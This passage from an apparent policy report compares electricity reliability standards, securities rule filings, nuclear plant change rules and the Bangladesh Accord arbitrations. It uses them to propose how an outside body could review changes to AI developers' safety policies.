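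FERC attached further instructions to its approval. Some commenters argued that certain plants connected by high-voltage direct current lines could overheat if they met the full requirements. Others wanted exemptions for plants already under development that would not be running by the effective date. FERC found both concerns plausible but thought the record contained too little discussion to settle them. It told NERC to decide within twelve months whether and how to address them. NERC also had to clarify what evidence an owner needs for an exemption. FERC let the rest of the standard take effect while the drafters worked on these weaknesses.

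The follow-up was much less contentious. According to Texas RE, the regional reliability organization for Texas, the revised standard won 90.75% approval in an ordinary ballot, and NERC had to file it by August 28, 2026.

#### The cold weather standard and the effect of a threat

NERC's board later went further with a standard on preparing power plants for extreme cold. According to NERC, the latest ballot had raised support by only 2%, leaving it far below two thirds, and FERC's deadline of March 27, 2025 was approaching. The board directed the committee to prepare a standard, allowed 45 days for public comment and scheduled a special meeting in March. It then sent the standard to FERC without the voters' approval, as RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* reported. FERC approved it, effective October 1, 2025.

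The board's power to override a vote can influence voters before the board uses it. Ken DeFontes, then the board's chair, warned that the board might have to act itself if a cold weather standard failed another ballot, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board May Force Action on Cold Weather Standard*. Voters who take such a warning seriously compare the draft with what the board might adopt, rather than with the old rule, which gives them a good reason to compromise. But if the board overrode voters often, companies might stop lending experts to a process whose result they could not affect. Requiring a government order before an override limits this risk, because the vote still decides ordinary cases.

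#### Data centers

AI data centers may soon come under the same system. Their demand for power can change almost instantly, and NERC has reported sudden drops that left grid operators little or no time to respond. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file standards for large computing facilities by December 31, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC had already planned to do this, but the order made its schedule binding.

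*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards passed their final ballot in October but still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC. They would apply to facilities that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's draft criteria in April for which facilities to regulate had set lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. The increase may be a sensible correction or a concession to the industry, but either way the drafting process narrowed the rule's reach before FERC reviewed the standards. FERC can reject the standards if it considers the thresholds too high, but grid operators would then wait longer for a binding rule.

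### Securities rules under section 19(b)

Stock exchanges write rules for the companies that trade on them, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit, writes rules for brokers. Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires these self-regulatory organizations to file proposed rule changes with the SEC and explain them. The SEC publishes each proposal and invites public comment.

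The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the change, disapprove it or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it. It can extend this period to 90 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. A change counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadline. FERC has no comparable deadline, so an electricity standard has no legal force until FERC acts.

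Automatic approval protects an exchange against a slow regulator but would be dangerous for an AI safety policy. A company could submit several complex changes at once, and an understaffed reviewer might let a looser rule through by running out of time. If changes failed when time ran out, the delay would hurt the company instead. A compromise would be to limit automatic approval to changes that tighten the policy.

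The SEC must approve a proposed change if it finds the change consistent with the Act, and must disapprove it otherwise, so it can't reject a lawful rule just because it would have preferred a different one. Under the SEC's rules of practice, the organization proposing a change must show that the change meets this standard. Under the joint panel design, a company that wanted to loosen its policy would carry a similar burden.

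Some changes take effect without waiting for this review.

| Kind of change | When it takes effect | What the SEC can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | On approval, or if the SEC misses its deadline | Approve or disapprove |
| Fees, interpretations of existing rules, internal administration | On filing | Suspend it within 60 days |
| Noncontroversial change | On filing, but normally not in use for 30 days | Suspend it within 60 days |
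| Emergency change | At once, if the SEC agrees that it is necessary | Review it after a prompt regular filing |

An exchange makes the initial decision about whether a change belongs in one of the faster categories, much as nuclear plant operators classify many of their own safety changes. It might therefore describe a controversial rule as a mere interpretation. The SEC can suspend such a change, but it has to notice the problem within 60 days, and the change is in effect in the meantime. If the SEC does suspend a change, it must open proceedings to approve or disapprove it.

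AI developers could adopt a similar procedure. Corrections and stricter rules would take effect when the company filed them, and an outside reviewer could suspend any that turned out to loosen the policy. Zhu's findings suggest that the reviewer should compare the old and new texts itself rather than rely on the company's summary. Any change that permitted an irreversible step, such as releasing a model's weights, would still need approval before taking effect.

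#### The SEC's power to amend rules

Section 19(c) lets the SEC add, delete or change rules of an exchange or FINRA. The SEC must publish its proposal and give the public and the organization concerned a chance to respond. It may not use this power on clearing agencies, which stand between buyers and sellers and complete their trades.

A dispute over shareholders' votes shows why an agency might want this power and how courts can limit it. For decades, the New York Stock Exchange refused to list companies that gave some common shares more votes than others. In the mid-1980s, it feared losing large companies to competing exchanges with looser rules, so it stopped enforcing its own. In 1986, it asked the SEC for permission to relax the rule. The SEC could have refused, but the competing exchanges would have kept their advantage.

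In 1988 the SEC instead adopted a rule for all the exchanges that restricted companies' ability to reduce existing shareholders' voting power. Two years later, in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, a federal appeals court struck the rule down because section 19(c) did not authorize the SEC to regulate how companies divide votes among their shareholders. The main exchanges later agreed on similar rules after the SEC encouraged them to.

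The exchange's reason for loosening its rule closely resembles the one Anthropic gave for ending its unilateral promise to pause. An outside body that oversees only one company can refuse such a change, but it can't remove the competitive pressure behind it. An agency with authority over all competitors can remove that pressure if its legal power covers the subject, but the SEC's did not.

### Susquehanna v. SEC

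In *Susquehanna International Group v. SEC* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected the SEC's approval of a plan by the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) because the agency had relied on OCC's own account of the plan. OCC completes all trades in stock options on US exchanges, and several of those exchanges owned it. To strengthen its finances, OCC filed a plan under section 19(b) in which its owners would contribute $150 million and promise up to $200 million more in an emergency, in return for dividends.

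Trading firms and exchanges that did not own OCC objected. They argued that the dividends were too generous and that trading firms would pay for them through higher fees or smaller refunds. The exchanges could not buy into the arrangement, so they also feared it would give the exchanges that owned OCC an unfair advantage. The SEC approved the plan in February 2016.

The court held that the SEC had to examine the evidence and reach its own conclusion. The SEC could use OCC's analysis only if it tested it, but the court found that it had simply accepted OCC's conclusions and OCC's description of its board's careful process. The board may well have been careful, but it was defending a plan that benefited the company's owners. The court did not decide whether the dividends were too high.

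The court sent the case back to the SEC but left the plan in effect. Eighteen months later, in February 2019, the SEC disapproved the plan because it did not have enough information to find that the plan complied with the Act. A court can make an agency do its job properly, but often too late to prevent the consequences, and in this case the owners benefited from a questionable change for years before the SEC rejected it.

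An outside body that reviewed AI safety policies could easily repeat the SEC's mistake in *Susquehanna*, because the developer runs most of the tests and knows the models best. If a developer proposed testing its models less often, the reviewer might accept an internal study showing that the extra tests found nothing. Under the court's reasoning, the reviewer would have to ask how the developer chose the tests, look at the underlying results and seek contrary evidence. It would not need to repeat every test, but it would still need technical staff and access to confidential data.

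The decision also gives reviewers a reason to demand better evidence before approving anything. A company that knows a court may overturn an approval based on its assurances benefits from supplying data at the start. OpenAI's outside assessors lack this leverage because they do not approve changes to its policy and no court reviews what OpenAI does with their findings.

### Remand and rewriting

Remand leaves the drafting to people who know the technology, but it also leaves them the advantage of proposing first. In the earlier example, where the existing rule was a weak 1, the company could propose its own ideal of 3 and expect the outsiders to accept. An agency that shared the outsiders' ideal of 8 but could only remand would be in the same position, because the rule would stay at 1 while the agency held out for something stricter. If the agency could write the rule itself, it would choose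 8.

Remand works much better for blocking a looser rule than for obtaining a stricter one, because the existing rule stays in force however often the agency sends a proposal back. A body that can only remand is therefore well placed to stop an AI developer from weakening its safety policy, but it needs more than that power to get the policy strengthened.

FERC can partly fill this gap by ordering a standard. It can identify the problem, specify what the solution must achieve and set a deadline, as it did for solar and wind plants. Section 321 then prevents the ballot from blocking compliance with the order. But the drafters still choose the technical details, and FERC needs to recognize when a detail makes the standard weaker than it looks.

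Rewriting requires more from the agency, which must understand the subject well enough to write a workable rule and defend it in court. The agency also bears more of the blame if the rule fails. The SEC has seldom used its power under section 19(c), but the power can still matter because an exchange that expects the SEC to impose a rule has a reason to draft an acceptable one itself.

For AI safety policies, letting an outside body send drafts back and order changes by a deadline looks more practical than giving it a general power to rewrite, because few outsiders could draft a good threshold for bioweapons capabilities without the company's help. If the company missed the deadline, the outside body could choose between drafts from insiders and outsiders, or impose a temporary rule. Without such a fallback, a company could keep a weak rule by producing one inadequate draft after another.

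### What both systems owe to statute

The electricity and securities systems work because companies cannot leave them. NERC's standards were largely voluntary until Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The Act let FERC certify an organization to write mandatory standards, and FERC chose NERC in 2006. Either body can now enforce the standards with penalties, which Congress originally capped at $1 million per violation per day. In securities, an exchange must register with the SEC, and most brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA.

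Statutes also give outsiders rights that a company could otherwise withdraw. NERC must provide reasonable notice, public comment, due process, openness and a balance of interests when it develops standards. People harmed by an agency's decision can often challenge it in court, as the trading firms did in *Susquehanna*. A contract with an AI developer could provide similar rights, but only if the developer agreed to them.

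Congress created these systems by assigning the power to draft, approve and enforce technical rules, and left the content to people who could revise it more often than Congress could. The same approach could suit AI, where the technology changes faster than legislation. But the process can still be slow: the solar and wind standard took nearly three years to go from FERC's order to enforcement, long enough for developers to release several generations of AI models.

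NERC is trying to speed up its procedure. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes proposals to simplify the ballot and expedite urgent standards. NERC would collect comments earlier and use ballots mainly to confirm agreement at the end. It would also replace the Standards Committee with a new subcommittee.

The proposals would change voting power as well as the length of the process. NERC plans to merge the two consumer segments into one and combine generators with marketers. If segments kept equal weight, consumers' share of the vote would fall from 20% to 12.5%, although a broader public interest segment might give their advocates another way to participate. The industry therefore has a direct interest in the voting rules as well as in the standards. NERC scheduled a ballot on the new procedure for October 16 to 26, 2026, and its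 board expects to vote on the full package in spring 2027. The new rules also need FERC's consent to take effect.

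## Nuclear plants: which safety changes need prior approval

The operator of a US nuclear power plant can change its emergency plan without prior approval if the change does not make the plan less effective. A change that would make the plan less effective first needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. A similar rule covers changes to the plant and its procedures. Under both rules, the operator makes the initial decision about whether a change needs approval.

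### Changes to the emergency plan

An emergency plan describes how a plant would respond to an accident, including who takes charge and how they warn the public. Under section 50.54(q) of the NRC's regulations, an operator may change the plan without approval only if the new plan still meets the NRC's emergency standards and the operator has an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. The NRC defines a reduction in effectiveness as a change that reduces the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function, meaning a capability or resource that the plant needs to prepare for or respond to a radiological emergency.

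Suppose an operator's plan requires extra radiation specialists to reach the plant within 60 minutes of an alarm, and the operator wants to allow 90. The operator needs approval because the change reduces its capability, even if 90 minutes would still meet the NRC's standards. The first condition, that a change not reduce capability, protects the level of safety the plan already provides, while the second, that the plan still meet the standards, only sets a minimum. The adequacy test in the FRONTIER Act resembles only the second condition.

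The NRC took a long time to make the test precise. An older version allowed changes that "do not decrease the effectiveness" of the plans, as an earlier NRC notice put it, and the agency was still clarifying that phrase in a draft notice years later (NRC, 2009). It revised the rule in 2011 and published its first guide to the new version that December (NRC, 2011). The guide lists the functions under each emergency standard, so an operator can compare a change with a specific function instead of a general idea of effectiveness.

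Nuclear plants need prior approval for some changes regardless of their effect, such as replacing the entire scheme of emergency action levels, the conditions that trigger an emergency declaration. AI capability thresholds play a similar role in a safety policy, and a rule could likewise require developers to get outside consent before replacing them.

When an operator changes its plan without approval, it must send the NRC a summary of its analysis within 30 days after the change takes effect. A proposal on the NRC's website, *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, would drop the reduced-effectiveness test and let operators make all such changes without prior approval, while keeping records for later inspection. That would bring the rule close to California's SB 53, under which AI developers explain a change only after making it.

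The NRC uses a different default for changes to quality assurance programs, which govern how a plant checks its own work. Changes submitted to the NRC count as accepted after 60 days if the agency has not replied sooner, much like changes to stock exchange rules.

### Changes to the plant and its procedures

Section 50.59 covers changes to the plant and procedures described in its safety analysis report, the document that explains how the plant works and how it would withstand accidents. An operator needs a license amendment if a change alters the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the license. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, which gives the text as of July 2026, it also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

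1. Make an accident more than minimally more frequent.
2. Make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely.
3. Make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse.
4. Make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse.
5. Create the possibility of a new type of accident.
6. Create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material.
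8. Depart from the method of evaluation that the safety analysis used.

The first four criteria allow minimal increases in risk, but 50.54(q) does not. The NRC revised the criteria in 1999 after disagreeing with the industry about the old rule, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014). Disagreements continued after the revision, and one inspector told the inspector general that the rule should give a specific value for "more than a minimal increase".

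Small increases can also add up, because operators compare each change with a safety report that already includes the earlier ones. If ten successive changes each made an accident 5% more frequent, the total increase would be about 63%. The fixed limits in the license and the seventh criterion restrict this drift but do not prevent it. A body reviewing an AI safety policy could compare each new version with both the original and the previous one.

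The eighth criterion is especially relevant to AI because it covers how a company measures safety. An operator can switch methods if the NRC has already approved the new one for the intended application. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not replace a demanding test for bioweapons capabilities with an easier one and then report that its models had become safer.

### How an operator classifies a change

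The operator first checks whether 50.59 applies and screens the change for possible adverse effects. If it finds none, it can proceed. Otherwise, it answers the eight questions in a written evaluation. If every answer is no, it can make the change, but must keep the evaluation and include a summary in a report it sends to the NRC at least every 24 months. If any answer is yes, it must apply for a license amendment and wait for the NRC to approve it before making the change.

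In 2014 the inspector general put the average at about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year, or about 49,000 a year nationwide. The NRC could hardly approve all of these changes in advance, and most are probably routine. Because operators classify their own changes, the NRC can concentrate on the few that matter, as long as operators identify them correctly.

Every three years, NRC inspectors check a sample of these decisions. Under the procedure in force in 2009, they reviewed 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 changes the operator had screened out. At the average rates, a plant with two reactors would complete about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings between inspections. Even the largest sample would cover 40% of the evaluations but less than 1% of the screenings.

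Screening, in which the operator decides whether a change needs an evaluation, is the weakest point in the process. Section 50.59 does not require operators to keep records of the changes they screen out or to report them to the NRC, though under industry guidance they should document their reasons. If an operator wrongly screens out a change, inspectors may have little evidence of the mistake.

The periodic reports did not make up for this. The inspector general examined how NRC project managers had handled 21 recent updates to plants' safety reports. The managers had reviewed only five within the required 90 days, and nine reviews took more than a year. Only two reviews mentioned the operators' reports of changes made under 50.59. One manager thought another group in the agency checked those reports, and a second thought regional inspectors used them for something else.

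### San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced the four steam generators at its San Onofre plant without a license amendment. Steam generators are large heat exchangers that use heat from the reactor to make steam. Edison expected the project to cost about $680 million and told the NRC in 2006 that it would proceed under 50.59. Since 1989, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under 50.59, while only six replacements had been made after a license amendment.

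The new generators, built by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had 9,727 tubes each, 377 more than the old ones. In its screening for Unit 2, Edison identified three changes in methods of evaluation that needed further review. In its evaluation, Edison marked the first seven criteria "N/A", answered no to the eighth and concluded that it did not need prior approval.

In late summer 2009, around the time installation began, a team of three NRC inspectors reviewed this package and 34 other items. The inspector assigned to the package spent two or three days on it and later said he had gone into the inspection right out of college. The team found no significant problems.

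On January 31, 2012, operators detected a leak in one of Unit 3's new generators, which had run for about 11 months. Southern California Edison estimated the leak at about 75 gallons a day and rising, and shut the reactor down. Eight tubes later failed pressure tests, according to the NRC (2012), and inspectors found unexpected wear in Unit 2. Edison closed both reactors permanently in June 2013, after what KPBS called a battle over whether it was safe to restart.

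#### Whether Edison needed approval

The inspector general found that the NRC had missed a chance in 2009 to identify weaknesses in Edison's review. The screening left out at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation, and Edison had not supported several of its conclusions. An NRC expert who later read the package said he would have told Edison its documentation was inadequate, but he could not tell from the package whether Edison had needed an amendment.

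One dispute concerned a computer program called ABAQUS, which Edison used in place of another program to calculate stresses. NRC inspectors decided in 2012 that the switch had not required a license amendment because the agency had approved ABAQUS for similar applications elsewhere. The inspector general pointed out that the rule requires approval for the "intended" application. The regional office answered that a Texas plant's license provided an acceptable example of such approval, but the two experts the inspector general consulted thought the NRC should not have closed the issue.

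Senior officials also disagreed on the larger question of whether Edison should have requested an amendment. A former deputy head of the regional office believed, in hindsight, that it should have. The acting director of the NRC's reactor office said he could not conclude either way until someone had examined the gaps in the record.

In October 2015, the NRC responded to a petition from the environmental group Friends of the Earth with its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*. The NRC concluded that Edison had been right not to seek an amendment but had committed one minor violation by giving an inadequate basis for its change of method. It chose not to investigate the inspector general's other concerns far enough to determine conclusively whether any of them would have required an amendment.

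#### What caused the leak

The NRC attributed the leak to Edison's failure to verify the design of the new generators, specifically how water and steam would flow through them and make the tubes vibrate. An NRC summary of the 2012 inspection linked the damage to modeling of that flow. In a separate inspection of Mitsubishi, the NRC found a potential problem with how the company controlled work shared between its design sections. NRC staff concluded that Edison's classification of the change was unrelated to the design error.

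An amendment would have given the NRC a chance to find the error, but officials disagreed about whether its reviewers would have found it. A former regional administrator thought they would have questioned a design that accepted up to 95% steam by volume in the flow, because no other plant exceeded 90%. The acting director of the reactor office doubted they would have caught the error. Another official noted that reviewers might accept the output of a company's model without finding a mistake in the model itself.

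Edison applied the eight criteria to a design it wrongly believed was sound. With hindsight, the former deputy head of the regional office thought the new generators failed the second criterion because they increased the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally. Even an honest company that underestimates a danger will often underestimate its need for approval, so self-classification is least reliable for the mistakes that most need outside review.

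The former regional administrator suggested that the NRC consider excluding some major design changes from 50.59, so that they would always need an amendment. The NRC (2015) instead described 17 actions to improve its oversight, including better assurance that plants complied with the rule. Better inspections help if an operator misapplies the criteria, but a fixed list of changes that always need approval also covers cases where the operator's analysis is wrong.

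### Applying the tests to Anthropic's exception for insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders in general. Under a rule like 50.54(q), Anthropic would have needed prior approval for this change. The relevant function would be protecting model weights from theft, and the promised protection became less effective because the new text excluded some insiders whom the old text covered. An outsider could establish this by comparing the two versions.

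The answer is less clear if effectiveness means Anthropic's ability to prevent theft. The company was about to activate the standard for the first time, so it may have been improving its security while weakening its promise. To judge this, an outsider would need to know how many employees could copy the weights, what would stop them and how quickly Anthropic would notice.

The minimal-increase test in 50.59 is even harder to apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year unless the company adds protection. With 50 such employees, the chance of at least one theft is about 0.5%. With 1,000, it is about 9.5%. If outside hackers already pose a 5% risk, 50 employees raise the total by about a tenth, while 1,000 almost triple it. Without the real number of employees, outsiders could not tell which case was closer.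 They would also have needed an agreed limit on what counted as minimal.

| Test | Result for the May 2025 change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new text promise less protection? | Yes | The old and new texts |
| Did Anthropic become less able to prevent theft? | Unknown | Staff access and security controls before and after |
| Did the risk of catastrophe rise more than minimally? | Disputed | An agreed risk estimate and limit |

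Anthropic's argument that such thefts would add little to the main risks could satisfy the third test, but it does not address the first. So whether Anthropic needed approval would have depended largely on which test was used.

Developers and outside reviewers could agree in advance on some measures of effectiveness, such as how many people can copy a model's weights without a colleague's approval. Raising that number from 20 to 200 would clearly reduce effectiveness. Other changes would be hard to judge even with good measures. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments, for example, reviewers would have had to weigh the frequency of tests against their quality, which they could not have done with a single number.

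A workable rule for AI could require outside review of any edit that removes a type of attacker from the policy, raises a threshold, lengthens a deadline or replaces a test. Reviewers could quickly approve the harmless edits. The company would classify all other edits itself, but it would have to record its reasons for each one and show them to the reviewers before the edit took effect. Inspections every three years would come far too late for a developer that revises its policy as often as Anthropic does.

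## The Bangladesh Accord: companies and unions under binding arbitration

In 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed a contract on factory safety in Bangladesh that closely resembles the joint panel described earlier. A committee with equal numbers from each side ran an inspection program, and either side could take a dispute to binding arbitration. Unions brought two cases in 2016, both about whether a brand had kept to the agreement. In neither case did the unions ask the arbitrators to change the agreement's rules.

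### Why the brands signed

On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka that housed garment production, collapsed. Levine and Ambast (2020), in *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, put the toll at more than 1,100 dead and 3,000 injured. Clothing brands rarely own the factories that supply them, so the companies with the most money and influence over the industry were usually not responsible for its buildings.

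Labor groups began negotiating a binding agreement with Gap in 2011, before the disaster, and the company contributed to the text. In October 2012 Gap refused to sign and announced its own program instead. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor rights group, objected that the company would control its own monitoring, give unions no role and make no binding commitments.

Brands signed the Accord within three weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse. According to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories were 40 brands, eight Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. In *Testimony of Scott Nova*, Nova (2014) told a US Senate committee that 151 brands from 21 countries had signed by February 2014. By July 2015, the number of brands had reached 220. The unions had asked for much the same thing before the collapse, but public outrage made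 it harder for the brands to refuse.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) bound the brands, which had to put pressure on their suppliers. If an inspector found a dangerous column or a locked exit, the brand had to require the factory to fix it by a deadline. If the factory refused to take part, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Brands also had to negotiate prices and other terms that let factories afford repairs, or help in another way, such as with loans. Each brand paid for the program in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

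### The steering committee

The brands elected three members of the steering committee. IndustriALL and UNI each appointed one, and the Bangladeshi unions supplied one more. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, chose a neutral chair. The agreement did not specify whether the chair could vote, but the rules that the Bangladesh Accord (2013) adopted in June made the position purely advisory.

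The committee tried to reach consensus and otherwise decided by majority. A majority was four of the six votes, so neither side could win without at least one vote from the other. Each member named another member to vote in their absence, which kept one side from winning merely because an opponent missed a meeting. Amending the committee's rules took five votes, so at least two had to come from each side.

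The committee hired the chief safety inspector, set the inspector's pay, and approved the budget and the inspection program, including its standards. Where international and national standards differed, the higher one applied, which settled in advance a question that could have divided the committee. According to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord announces establishment of factory safety inspection standards*, the standards drew largely on Bangladesh's national building code and followed talks that the ILO organized.

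Once the committee had appointed an inspector, it could not interfere with inspections or the publication of reports without clear evidence of incompetence or malfeasance. The inspector had two weeks to write each report and no more than six weeks to publish it. OpenAI's outside assessors have much less freedom.

Factory owners had no seat on the committee, though they had to make the repairs. They could only join an advisory board with government officials, unions, brands and nonprofits. Excluding them from the committee made agreement easier, but it meant the committee lacked people who knew the buildings and were affected by its decisions.

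### From the committee to a national court

A brand or union could file a petition alleging that another signatory had broken the Accord. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote, and either party could then appeal to arbitration. Under the committee's rules, a party could also go to arbitration if the committee did not reach a majority. Any committee member could refer a disagreement about what the Accord meant.

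The arbitrators' decision was final, and a court in the losing party's home country could enforce it. The agreement relied on the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. A union that won against a Swedish brand, for example, could ask a Swedish court to make the brand pay. None of the AI companies' voluntary policies gives outsiders a comparable right.

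The arbitration clause was poorly drafted, perhaps because the parties were in a hurry. It referred arbitrators to the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national legislation, instead of a set of rules for running a case. It also did not specify where a case would take place or which country's law applied. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) praised the agreement but said a specialist could have improved the clause with a quick review. An AI developer that promised to obey an outside body would have to settle these details beforehand, because a company in the middle of a dispute has little reason to help fill the gaps.

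### The two arbitrations

IndustriALL and UNI accused two global fashion brands of failing to make suppliers complete repairs by the mandatory deadlines and of failing to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. The claims covered hundreds of factories. The unions wanted the arbitrators to declare the brands in breach of the agreement, order them to set aside money for repairs, and award workers extra pay for dangerous conditions.

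The committee, which had a neutral chair, began by investigating each charge. One brand representative and one union representative met with the accused company and reviewed its documents. In the second case, both investigators agreed that the brand had no systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016. The committee nevertheless split three to three, with every brand member rejecting the charge and every union member supporting it, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017).

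The unions took both cases to arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organization in The Hague, administered the cases, and the same three arbitrators heard both. Each side appointed one arbitrator, but they could not agree on the third, so the organization's secretary-general chose him.

| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Unions file | July 8, 2016 | October 11, 2016 |
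| Third arbitrator appointed | February 3, 2017 | February 3, 2017 |
| Arbitrators accept the claims for decision | September 4, 2017 | September 4, 2017 |
| Parties report a settlement | December 15, 2017 | January 18, 2018 |
| Time from filing to settlement | About 17 months | About 15 months |

#### Whether a tie was a decision

The brands argued that the arbitrators could not hear the claims. The Accord allowed an appeal against a "decision" of the committee, and the brands said an evenly split committee had not made one. They also argued that a proper decision required a document analyzing the evidence.

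The arbitrators rejected the objection. The agreement did not specify what a decision had to contain, and the 21-day deadline suggested that nobody had expected a long written judgment. The committee had done enough by investigating each charge, discussing it and recording its conclusion.

This ruling was essential because, if the brands had won, their three committee members could have blocked any claim against a brand by voting against it. An agreement that creates a joint panel for AI safety policies should therefore state that a claim can go to the deciding body after a tie or a missed deadline.

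#### Secrecy

The unions wanted the names of the brands, the pleadings and the rulings to be public. The brands wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret and warned of irreparable damage to their reputations. The arbitrators saw a genuine public interest in an agreement that protected more than two million workers, but they noted that the Accord kept links between particular brands and factories confidential. They allowed basic information and redacted rulings to be published but kept the brands' names secret.

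The compromise let other signatories learn how the arbitrators interpreted the agreement. But customers could not tell which brands were accused, so the cases put little public pressure on those brands. Keeping the accused company anonymous would be nearly impossible in AI, because a dispute over a published safety policy would usually identify the developer.

#### Money and time

Each case required an initial deposit of €150,000, split equally between the unions and the brand. The unions therefore had to pay €150,000 across the two cases before the arbitrators had ruled on anything, on top of their legal fees. Large union federations can afford this, but a small nonprofit probably could not. In the first case, the parties later split the costs of the arbitrators and the court equally.

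Both cases settled before the hearing scheduled for March 2018. The threat of a binding award may well have persuaded the brands to settle. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) in the first case records that the brand had met its settlement obligations by late June, but does not state how much the brand paid or how many factories benefited. Without the settlement terms, it is hard to judge how much of their claim the unions recovered.

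Almost 14 months passed between the first filing and the ruling that the arbitrators could hear the claims. That delay may be tolerable when the remedy is money for repairs, although workers remained at risk in the meantime. Arbitration this slow would be useless for most disputes over AI safety policies. Anthropic revises its policy so often that the text in dispute could be several versions out of date before the first ruling.

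### Breaking a rule and changing one

Labor lawyers distinguish disputes over rights under an existing agreement from disputes over the terms of a new one. Both arbitrations were of the first kind. The arbitrators would have decided whether the brands had enforced existing deadlines, not whether the deadlines should be shorter or the standards stricter.

The Accord probably did not give them that power. Its arbitration clause covered disputes "arising under" the agreement, and a proposal to change the agreement does not arise under it. The committee could approve new inspection standards, but if it had split over a stricter standard, a member who wanted that standard would have had to argue that the existing text already required it.

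Boiler inspections illustrate the difference between interpreting the agreement and extending it. The 2013 text referred to "building, fire and electrical safety". If the committee had disagreed about inspecting boilers, an arbitrator might have decided that "building safety" included them. Otherwise, the unions would have had to persuade the brands to extend the agreement. The program now inspects boilers.

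An arbitrator would be valuable in AI even with only the power to interpret developers' safety policies. Under a clause like the Accord's, an arbitrator rather than OpenAI could have decided which protections the company's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI could still have rewritten the requirement immediately afterward.

The Accord is therefore good evidence that companies will sometimes let an outsider judge whether they have kept their promises, but not that they would let an outsider decide what they promise.

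### How the agreement itself changed

The brands and unions changed the main terms by negotiating a new agreement each time the old one was about to expire. The 2013 text ran for five years and contained no procedure for amending or renewing it. If the two sides disagreed about the next version, no arbitrator could impose one.

In 2018, more than 190 brands signed a three-year successor to the Accord that filled gaps in the arbitration clause, most of which the two cases had exposed. The new clause chose Dutch law, placed proceedings in The Hague under the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and specified the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, which are designed for running a case. The unions and brands had disagreed over whether Dutch or Bangladeshi law applied, and the arbitrators never had to decide.

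The next renewal nearly failed. On May 21, 2021, ten days before the agreement was due to expire, the unions publicly walked out of the talks. A week later the two sides extended the existing commitments for three months (Paton, 2021, *Fears for Bangladesh garment workers as safety agreement nears an end*). The new International Accord took effect that September with only 77 brands (IndustriALL, *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*). More than 175 had joined by the end of its first year.

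An expiry date changes the bargaining because the old rule no longer continues by default. In the earlier example, the company's ideal was 3, the outsiders' ideal was 8, and an existing rule of 6 survived because either side could refuse to change it. If the rule instead lapses to 0 when talks fail, the outsiders would accept 3 rather than 0, and the company would accept anything up to 6. The outsiders can then keep the old rule only if they win the largest concession the company is willing to make.

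The 2023 version reduced this problem. It runs for three years and renews automatically for another three (International Accord, 2023). Maquila Solidarity Network's *Agreement reached on new 6-year International Health and Safety Accord* explains that it is a framework for separate programs in Bangladesh and Pakistan, with room for other countries, and that a brand must join at least one program. The steering committee has grown to 15 members and still has an ILO chair. International Accord's *Governance* now lists 2021 labor arbitration rules, designed for speed, alongside the UNCITRAL rules.

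Some deadlines remain despite automatic renewal. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* reported that the Bangladesh agreement was due to expire on December 31, 2026, and that the parties were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

#### Factory owners gain a vote

The committee also gave up direct control of inspections in Bangladesh. In June 2020 a new national body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over the work. Its board has 18 seats, divided equally among labor groups, brands and factory owners. The brands' contract with the unions remains legally binding, but labor's share of the votes over the inspection program has fallen from half to a third. When brands and owners agree, they have 12 of the 18 votes.

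Miran Ali, a vice president of the factory owners' association, welcomed the end of what he described as foreigners telling Bangladeshis what to do. His objection is reasonable, since the first committee reserved only one seat for Bangladeshi unions and none for owners. But owners pay for many of the repairs, so giving them more votes could weaken the standards. Including everyone a rule affects can make a panel fairer but less independent of the businesses it oversees.

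#### Leaving and returning

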